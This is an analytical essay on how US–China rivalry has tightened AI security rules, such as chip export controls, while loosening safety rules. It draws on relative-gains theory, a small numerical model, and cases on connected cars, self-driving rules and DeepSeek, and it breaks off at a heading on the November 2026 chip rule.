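# Tighter security rules and looser safety rules in the AI rivalry between states

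## What counts as a security rule and what counts as a safety rule

Some government rules on artificial intelligence (AI) keep advanced AI, and the computer chips needed to build it, from foreign rivals. Others protect people who use AI systems or are affected by them. Since 2022, rules aimed at rivals have mostly become stricter. Governments have withdrawn, delayed or made voluntary several rules that protect the public, but have tightened others. This mixed record only partly supports the common claim that rivalry between the United States and China, the leading AI powers, weakens AI rules.

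In 2026 the United States tightened its security rules on AI chips but left safety testing of AI models voluntary. On November 19 a rule took effect that extends US chip controls to rented computing power. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that it knows will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, presented the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. (The bureau writes "super intelligence" because President Trump has told agencies to use that term for AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).)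 Developers were still not required to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Trump's executive order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government early access to certain models but gives agencies no authority to require a license for a release. Bills that would make approval compulsory were still proposals in early December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

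### Three questions to ask of a rule

A security rule is meant to keep AI capability, or the means of building it, from foreign rivals and thieves. A safety rule is meant to protect users, bystanders or the public from harm by AI systems, whoever makes them. A dual-purpose rule is meant to do both. Official labels are a poor guide, since a government can present almost any measure as either. A better test is whom the rule protects, whom it burdens and who enforces it.

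The answer about protection determines whether a rule is a security rule or a safety rule. The answers about who bears the burden and who enforces the rule are evidence of its purpose, and they matter most when its stated aims are vague. A rule is probably a security rule if it falls mainly on foreign buyers and a trade or intelligence office enforces it. It is probably a safety rule if it falls on domestic companies and consumer agencies or private plaintiffs enforce it. Neither sign is conclusive, and agencies' remits can overlap. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Germany's planned AI institute will give "security" to the country's information-security office and "safety" to its network regulator. But the decision founding the institute seems to be mainly about what advanced models mean for cybersecurity, so the two agencies may end up studying the same danger.

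Five examples show the test at work.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Whom it burdens | Who enforces it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to export advanced chips | The state, against a rival's AI | Foreign buyers and the home firms that supply them | Export-control office | Security |
| Safeguard against theft of model weights | The developer and the state | The home developer | Varies; often nobody, where the safeguard is voluntary | Security, with some dispute |
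| Hacking test before release | Government networks, hospitals, banks, utilities | The home developer | Security agencies, by agreement | Dual-purpose |
| Hiring-bias audit | Job applicants | Employers and software vendors | City or state agency | Safety |
| Chatbot rule for minors | Children and teenagers | Chatbot companies | State authorities or private lawsuits | Safety |

The chip license is easy to classify. It is an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on giving foreign nationals access to them. The limit on access lets the government restrict a service that never leaves the country. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used an export control to make the AI company Anthropic deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models.

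Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A duty to guard them counts as a security rule because it is aimed at thieves. But the thief might be a criminal gang that wants to defraud the public, in which case the duty also protects ordinary people. The domestic developer bears the cost, as it usually does with a safety rule. Someone who worries more about gangs than about the Chinese government could reasonably call the duty both a security rule and a safety rule.

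The hacking test is harder to place. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Trump's June order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, based on a classified assessment of their hacking ability, so a model with other dangerous skills but little hacking ability would presumably be excluded. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by analysts at the Congressional Research Service, describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is building human values into a model, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. This separates dangers that arise inside the model from dangers that come from attackers. Judged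 by whom it protects, however, the test serves both purposes, because it also protects people such as hospital patients, who depend on the hospital's computers running. The paper's distinction is still useful, since a model can pass every hacking test and still give its users dangerous advice.

Both safety rules have examples in American law. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists New York City's law on bias audits for automated hiring and a California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. The California law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, follow a crisis protocol on suicide and self-harm, and remind minors to take breaks. It also gives people a right to sue. The hiring audit counts as a safety rule under the broader definition, because an applicant rejected by a biased program has been harmed by an AI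 system. Some writers reserve "safety" for catastrophes and would class the audit as a civil rights rule.

China makes the chatbot row harder to classify. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces rules that protect minors, but it also polices speech that the state considers a threat. Controls that protect a government from its own citizens fit neither definition and need separate treatment.

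Legal scholars more often sort AI rules by what the rules attach to. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate between regulating AI models and regulating their uses, and propose regulating large developers as companies instead. Sorting rules this way helps a legislator drafting a statute. It is less helpful for explaining why security rules tightened while safety rules loosened in 2026, because a chip license and a hacking test both attach to the technology rather than its uses, even though they protect different people.

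### When a rule has tightened

A change in what the law requires, whom it covers or how officials enforce it counts as tightening or loosening a rule, but a speech does not.

Loose language does the most damage when it obscures whether a measure is legally binding. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, separates hard law, which carries penalties or can halt an activity, from soft law, such as guidelines and pledges. People use the word "regulation" for both Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and the European Union's AI Act, but the British approach contains no binding requirements, while the Act carries fines. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made safety commitments. These are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), so they may change what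 the companies do, but they do not tighten a rule.

A rule's scope can grow while its basic requirement stays the same, as when BIS extended its license requirement for shipped chips to rented ones. Enforcement can also change while the text stays the same. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another year and a half. The loosening dates from the May announcement, because exporters could stop worrying about the rule then.

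Government pressure without a legal duty is hard to classify, and the American testing program has many examples. In June 2026, days after Trump signed the order that ruled out licensing, the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concluded that the program was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same view. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because by mid-October the government had still not published the framework for the tests, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. The export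 control was a legal act and counts as tightening. OpenAI's compliance with a request is a change in practice, and it is better to record it that way than to ignore it or treat it as a licensing law.

All this makes counting laws risky. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS used the November 2026 chip rule both to add the license for rented computing power and to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. A tally would show one rule gained and one lost, even though the license binds suppliers from November and BIS had already given up enforcing what it removed. Preemption, in which federal law displaces US state laws, distorts a count even more, because one new federal statute could eliminate dozens of state protections and still count as an additional AI law.

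### Two views of competition

People who expect rivalry to weaken rules usually have a race to the bottom in mind. A government fears that strict rules will send investment abroad or make it lose its technical lead, so it relaxes them. Its rivals notice and relax theirs, and everyone may end up with weaker protection than they would have chosen if the others had kept their rules. In Washington the argument is often that China will not regulate its AI companies, so it is too risky for America to regulate its own. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the premise, pointing out that China already requires a security assessment before a public launch. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* sets the EU's plan to delay parts of its AI Act beside Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The timing suggests a race to the bottom, but it doesn't show that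 one government loosened its rules because the other did, as the theory requires. The same lobbying on both continents could also explain it.

The arms-race view is about capability more than rules. In security studies, an arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by rivals reacting to each other. The arms-race view of AI treats chips, data centers and models as something like weapons, which a state should accumulate quickly and keep from its enemy. American officials talk this way openly. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan on a "race to achieve global dominance" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's judgment that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Susannah Glickman, an academic, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute object to the effect on domestic politics, arguing that arms-race logic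 makes any restraint on a company start to look unpatriotic. Such talk does not establish that an arms race exists, because the term refers to a military build-up and much of the competition in AI is over commercial products.

### Two accounts of the mixed pattern

Scholars often describe American federal AI policy as light. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, call it piecemeal and voluntary. Two accounts dispute that Washington has stepped back.

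In *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, an opinion piece in The Guardian that October, Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) argued that the US government takes a hands-off approach to applications such as chatbots and image generators but intervenes heavily in the technology's building blocks, above all chips. They called this approach "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core" and saw it under both Biden and Trump. In their account, early AI rules, like the EU's, addressed discrimination and surveillance, and later American and Chinese rules addressed national security. A third wave now combines the two concerns, which they think works better.

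Surface rules roughly correspond to safety rules, and core, or building-block, rules to security rules. Alanoca and Lévesque count China's restrictions on models among the building-block rules, but these are partly meant to protect the public from deepfakes. A government can also intervene without making rules stricter. Their evidence of Trump's intervention on chips includes his pursuit of deals with countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and a deal that allows more chip exports loosens controls.

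The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who worked on science policy in the Biden White House, objects to calling the Trump administration's whole approach to AI deregulatory. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, published in *Science* in January 2026, she grants that the administration has rescinded Biden-era safety policies. A week later, at the event recorded in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), she listed the other means by which it steers AI: shares in companies such as Intel, export controls, visas, research funding and attempts to preempt state law. She worries about accountability. An agency writing an ordinary regulation has to publish it, take comments and answer to the courts, whereas officials can settle the terms of a government shareholding in private. The November 2026 chip rule fits her complaint only in part. BIS is taking public comments on it until January 19, 2027, but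 the rule became binding the day it was published, before BIS had considered any comments.

Alanoca and Lévesque mostly ask which part of the technology the government controls, and they see continuity between two presidents. Nelson asks how the government exercises control and who can challenge it, and she sees the Trump administration as unusually interventionist. She also counts actions that are not rules about AI, such as visa decisions and share purchases. The two accounts differ most clearly on preemption. Alanoca and Lévesque mention the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered as one sign that makes America look deregulatory, while Nelson sees federal moves to override the states as an exercise of power over AI. She is right, but overriding a state law can still loosen a safety rule. That happens if, for example, the law makes a chatbot company follow a crisis protocol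 when a teenager talks about suicide and no federal rule replaces it.

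## Why rivalry favors rules that burden the rival

Almost every rule on AI slows somebody down, at home or abroad. Without a rival, a government would weigh that slowdown against the protection the rule provides. With one, it also has reason to compare how much the rule slows the rival with how much it slows the home industry. This gives it a motive to tighten rules that mainly burden the rival and loosen rules that mainly burden companies at home. Since security rules tend to burden foreigners and safety rules tend to burden home companies, this motive could produce tighter security rules and looser safety rules even if nobody decided that safety matters less.

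The ideas behind this argument predate the AI rivalry. They come from international relations and the economics of competition, and they have known weak points.

### Relative gains

Suppose a trade deal would make two states richer, but one of them by twice as much. The state that gains less will sign if it cares only about its own wealth, but it may refuse if it fears the other will turn the larger gain into military or bargaining power. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states from each other, think this concern is strong. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that more optimistic theorists misunderstood how far the lack of such an authority discourages cooperation. By the same reasoning, a state may accept a rule that burdens its own companies if the rule burdens the rival's companies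 more.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less once more of them compete. The reason is roughly that a state which gives up a profitable exchange to hold back one competitor falls behind all the others that keep trading. Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied in a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) with a further proof that his main result did not depend on those assumptions.

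AI has features of both situations. The contest over frontier models is mostly between two states, but chips and data centers involve many more countries. A control that blocks a sale by an American firm may therefore benefit a supplier in a third country and leave the United States no further ahead. By Snidal's reasoning, the EU gains less from holding back either of the two stronger AI powers because it has to worry about both.

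### Raising a competitor's costs

Economists have described a similar incentive among companies. A firm can drive out a competitor by cutting its own prices, but it loses money while it waits. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that making the competitor's production more expensive can work better. The competitor cuts its output quickly, so the firm can raise its price or market share at once, even if the competitor stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out competitors while costing the firm that supports it almost nothing.

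A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. Salop and Scheffman mention an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small firms, which relied heavily on labor, than for the dominant firms, which used more machinery. For a government, the parallel is a control that reduces its own chip companies' sales somewhat but hurts the rival's AI developers much more. The parallel is loose because governments pursue more than profit, but in both settings a third party tends to bear part of the cost. In Salop and Scheffman's market, consumers usually do, through higher prices.

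Whether such a rule passes depends on who can resist it. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, treated regulation as something like an auction, in which the firms that would gain from a rule have to outbid those that would lose. In their extreme case, the winners must pay as much as the losers stand to lose, so the rule that passes is the one that maximizes total industry profit. Foreign firms bid at a disadvantage because most of their owners and workers can't vote in the country that makes the rule, and US law bars foreign nationals from contributing to election campaigns. Legislators can therefore ignore much of these firms' losses, and a rule that would fail if both sides were domestic may pass.

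Foreign buyers cannot vote in the country that restricts them, but their supplier there can lobby to loosen the rules. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, with persuading Trump to let the company resume sales of its H20 chips to China.

### Securitization

Calling something a security matter can also change how a government makes rules about it. The scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitization, the process of presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies emergency measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a passage describing it as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Ordinary rules go through bargaining, in which an industry complains about the cost, a ministry offers an exemption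 and the opposition asks for evidence. A government can skip much of this when people accept an issue as a threat to survival. The threat need not be real, because securitization requires only that people find the portrayal persuasive.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press. They distinguish talk of threats, which involves a named adversary and supports exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which involves no clear enemy and supports precautions within normal regulation. In their coding of themes, regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with an adversary once, while militarization appeared with an adversary 18 times. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. If this pattern is typical, people arguing for chip controls cite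 an adversary, but people arguing for hiring audits do not. However, the researchers chose the texts themselves, and these counts cannot show that a way of talking caused any rule.

Talk of a foreign threat can also work against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. One of his examples is a 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

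Securitization may not have this effect in every country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which words appear near each other in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with robustness and reliability. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and in the Chinese texts it was most closely associated with stability. Where officials don't sharply distinguish safety from security, a sense of threat may lead them to tighten rules on domestic companies as well.

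### A model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It covers relative gains and relative burden, and leaves out votes and rhetoric.

A state chooses how strict to make its safety rules, s, and its security rules, x. Both can slow AI development at home and abroad. Home capability is a and rival capability is b:

a = a0 − αs − γx

b = b0 − δs − βx

Here a0 and b0 are the levels of capability without any rules. The Greek letters measure how much capability one unit of strictness costs. A safety rule costs α at home and δ in the rival state, and a security rule costs γ at home and β in the rival state. The state's payoff is

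(10s − s²/2) + (4x − x²/2) + 2a + r(a − b)

The first bracket is the protection that safety rules give the public, which grows until s reaches 10 and then shrinks. The second is the direct benefit of security rules, such as less theft, and it peaks at x = 4. The term 2a is the value of AI capability for its own sake. The last term is the concern for relative gains, where r is the weight on relative position. At r = 0, the state does not care how the rival is doing.

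To find the best s, consider making safety rules slightly stricter. For each unit, the state gains 10 − s in protection, loses 2α in home capability and changes the value of its relative position by −r(α − δ). At the best level these add up to zero, so

s = 10 − 2α − r(α − δ)

The same steps for security rules give

x = 4 − 2γ − r(γ − β)

Neither can go below zero. The table shows how four rules change as rivalry intensifies.

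| Rule | Cost at home | Cost to the rival | Strictness at r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule that slows only home firms | α = 1 | δ = 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Control that hurts the rival more | γ = 1 | β = 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Control that hurts home firms more | γ = 1.5 | β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety rule that hurts the rival more | α = 1 | δ = 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

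As rivalry intensifies, whether a rule gets stricter or looser depends on which side it burdens more, not on whether it is called a security rule or a safety rule. The security control that mainly hurts home firms disappears by r = 2, while the safety rule that mainly hurts the rival gets stricter. A data-storage requirement that home companies already meet and foreign apps do not would also mainly hurt the rival, much like the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example. If a safety rule slows both sides equally, r drops out of the formula. With α and δ both at 1, s stays at 8 however intense the rivalry becomes.

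Rivalry can also make rules too strict. At r = 3, the safety rule that mainly hurts the rival reaches a strictness of 11, past the point where extra strictness protects the public. The control that mainly hurts the rival reaches 8, where its direct benefit has fallen back to zero and the state keeps it only for the damage it does to the rival.

Much of the dispute over deregulation can be read as a dispute about α. If a safety rule reduces neither side's capability, the best s is 10 at every value of r, and rivalry is no reason to loosen the rule. Abiri comes close to this position, saying companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their development while unclear liability delays them. But he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI.

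Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead gained through deregulation will not last. If Chinese developers catch up partly by learning from American models, an American rule that slows American development also slows Chinese development. In that case, δ is closer to α than it looks, and loosening the rule gives less of an advantage.

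The model assumes that the state knows all these burdens in advance, which no government does. It also assumes that the rival does not react, though the rival's reaction can change the result.

### Foreign software and domestic self-driving cars

Cars offer a rare chance to compare a security rule and a safety rule on the same product. In January 2025 the Biden administration banned the sale of new cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies with close ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban's stated purpose is to stop a foreign state from collecting data through cars or interfering with them. BIS, which also administers the chip controls, administers the ban. The Trump administration kept it. At the start of December 2026, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) explained to readers why they could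 not buy certain electric cars in the United States.

American companies bear some of the cost. Ford builds its Lincoln Nautilus SUV in China, and AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) described Ford and other carmakers rushing in June to get permission to keep selling models they had sold in the United States for years. Each permission makes the rule more attractive to Washington, because it lowers the burden on an American firm while leaving Chinese suppliers under the ban.

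Some members of Congress want to go further, and proposed ownership thresholds could affect even carmakers headquartered outside China (Yu 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). But Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in July that the Connected Vehicle Security Act would need substantial revision before it could become law (Li 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). The model predicts resistance at this point, because the existing ban already covers the most obvious Chinese targets and a wider one would add proportionally more to the burden on everyone else.

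By contrast, the federal government loosened some of its rules for American self-driving cars. In April 2025 the Transportation Department narrowed the crash reporting it requires from companies. It also opened an exemption program to self-driving cars built in the United States, which had previously covered only imported vehicles. In June it promised faster decisions on a separate exemption that companies need to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the April changes by saying that America was in an innovation race with China. Companies still had to report serious crashes, and the department could still order recalls.

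The pair fits the incentive well because the software ban falls mostly on Chinese companies, while the crash reports and design standards fall mostly on American ones. The ban may also strengthen the motive for loosening safety rules. If Chinese cars were on American roads, a strict American safety rule would burden Chinese carmakers too. With those cars shut out, the rule slows only the companies that can still sell in the United States, so the ban pushes the model's δ toward zero.

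China's own car rules fit this pattern less well. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reported in July that new cars with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. Chinese brands sell most of the cars in China, so most of the burden falls on Chinese carmakers. A government concerned only with its position against the United States would have hesitated to impose these rules. Remote management may also appeal to the Chinese state for reasons unrelated to crashes.

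### DeepSeek on government devices

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. Within weeks, Texas, New York, other US states and Australia banned its app from government devices. The US defense authorization law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. But in remarks published in February 2025 by the Internet Governance Project, a research group, Trump called DeepSeek's technology "a very good development" because it would make AI cheaper.

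The device bans are weaker evidence for the incentive than they first appear. They don't burden American AI companies and may bring them customers. With γ = 0, the best x in the model is already 4 at r = 0, so a government that doesn't care about its relative position might impose the same ban just to keep official data off servers in China. The bans also do little to hold DeepSeek back, because they don't apply to private users and anyone can download R1's weights and run the model without the app.

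### Other explanations for the pattern

Lobbying by domestic firms could produce the same pattern. American carmakers gain when Chinese cars stay out, and American developers of self-driving cars gain from lighter rules. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the United States uses national security to justify concentrating control of computing infrastructure. According to the paper, controls based on computing power restrict the most resource-intensive models, while some plausible weapons uses remain possible on less restricted hardware.

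Salop and colleagues offer a partial test for lobbying. If a rule is not a plausible way to raise competitors' costs and earn monopoly profits, profit-seeking by the industry cannot explain it. A rule that is a plausible way to do so is only weak evidence of lobbying, because a rule that enriches producers can also benefit the public. Decisions in which a home company's profits conflict with the country's relative position provide better evidence. Approving the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China looks like such a decision, and Nvidia got its way. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales as a way to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and officials who believed that could also have approved them for strategic reasons.

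Party ideology explains the loosening better than the tightening. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order soon after taking office, and the change of party is an obvious explanation for the new approach to self-driving cars. The most useful evidence here, however, comes from rules that survived a change of party or changed without one. The chip controls and the ban on Chinese car software began under Biden and continued under Trump. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how, on safety, the Trump administration first gave technology firms a relatively free hand, then signaled more caution with the June 2026 executive order and a national security memorandum. Ideology alone cannot account for that shift, because the president and his party were the same.

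Real differences in risk are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Chinese government has more power over a Chinese software supplier than over an American one, and an order to disable thousands of cars at once would be a different kind of danger from a faulty braking system. A state with r = 0 might still ban the supplier and relax a reporting rule it considered wasteful. If risk drives policy, we would expect rules to follow evidence about the danger. Officials would treat equally vulnerable software from other countries with similar suspicion, and would tighten self-driving rules after serious crashes even when only American companies would bear the cost. If relative burden drives policy, we would expect the home companies' share of the cost to affect the rules even when the danger is the same.

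American law gives presidents another reason to prefer security rules. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that constitutional powers, legal institutions and relations between government and industry determine which strategies a state can use against its rivals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch impose export controls without a new vote in Congress, while a general duty to test AI models before release would need new legislation. A president who wants to act quickly on AI will therefore tend to use export controls, even if he cares little about how the burdens are divided.

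The car rules suggest that presidential power is not the whole explanation. Federal agencies already had the authority to make both kinds of rule, and they tightened the security rules while loosening the safety rules. Comparing countries would help test the explanation, especially countries where the government needs the legislature's consent for both export controls and safety duties. If the same pattern appears there, presidential power cannot be its main cause.

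DeepSeek's R1 came close to providing another test, because it made China look like a stronger competitor within days while American institutions and party control stayed the same. If concern for relative position drives policy, the following months should have brought tighter controls on China and lighter rules at home. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider more chip controls, and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries. The Transportation Department relaxed its self-driving rules in April, though under an administration already inclined to deregulate. The government blocked sales of the H20 chip to China that spring, then allowed them again in the summer after Huang's lobbying.

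## Export controls on chips and computing power

The H20 reversal was one of several. BIS has changed its rules on AI chips for China many times since October 2022, usually to tighten them but sometimes to relax them. These rules are a good test of the relative-burden argument because they slow Chinese AI developers but also cost Nvidia, one of the largest American companies, a lot of business.

### How a chip control works

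BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running advanced models, scores a little under 16,000. Since late 2023 the strictest controls have applied to chips that score 4,800 or more, and to some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

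A company needs a license to send a chip above the threshold to certain destinations. The strictness of this requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless it has a strong reason to approve it, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably without removing the license requirement, as it did in January 2026.

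BIS sorts destinations into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and lists Macau separately. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, such as the H200, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

A Chinese company could get around controls based only on destination by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Some license requirements therefore depend on where the buyer is headquartered, and others on what the buyer will do with the chips. The end-use controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the use, which under the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller gains little by not asking. BIS can also require licenses for exports to countries where it thinks traders are passing chips on to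 China.

### The changes in order

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips sent to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds; licenses for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licenses worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
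| Summer 2025 | H20 sales to China allowed | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls on companies owned by blacklisted firms | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Those controls suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms | Same law, firmer enforcement |
| November 2026 | Licenses for rented computing power and five more countries | Tighter |

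The October 2022 threshold depended on both a chip's processing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China whose slower connections allowed it to sell them without a license. In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test, and both chips fell under the controls. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS also began requiring notice of some exports just below the threshold and exempted chips for consumer applications.

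The Biden administration added more controls in its last weeks (Cleary, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set a worldwide license requirement with exceptions. For example, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have obtained a single authorization to build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries (*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

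Chip companies and allied governments protested, and BIS dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. The same day, it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips from China's Huawei risked breaking US export law, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration removed a burden on friendly countries and their American suppliers while adding one on a Chinese competitor.

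The September 2025 rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

### Permission to sell to China

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 export thresholds, so it could sell the chip in China without a license until the U.S. government began requiring one in April 2025. When the government allowed sales to resume that summer, Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from them.

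Allowing H200 sales was a bigger concession, because the chip scores more than six times as high as the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its review policy on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips already on sale in the United States that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not.

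The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. Its shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that barred users cannot rent the chips, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

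BIS relaxed its review only for exports from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff on entry. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff covers chips that meet the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff may have been legally safer than the revenue share in the H20 deal.

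BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so under the written rules Tencent had a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore.

Some exporters doubted that such foreign facilities needed a license. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had then said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, so exporters could no longer rely on the confusion to ship without a license. Legitimate data centers could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

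Few H200 chips reached China at first, even after the United States approved exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the number shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026)). Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licenses (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China also required import licenses, and James (2026) reported in August that the first chips were arriving under them (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

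Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

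### The November 2026 rule

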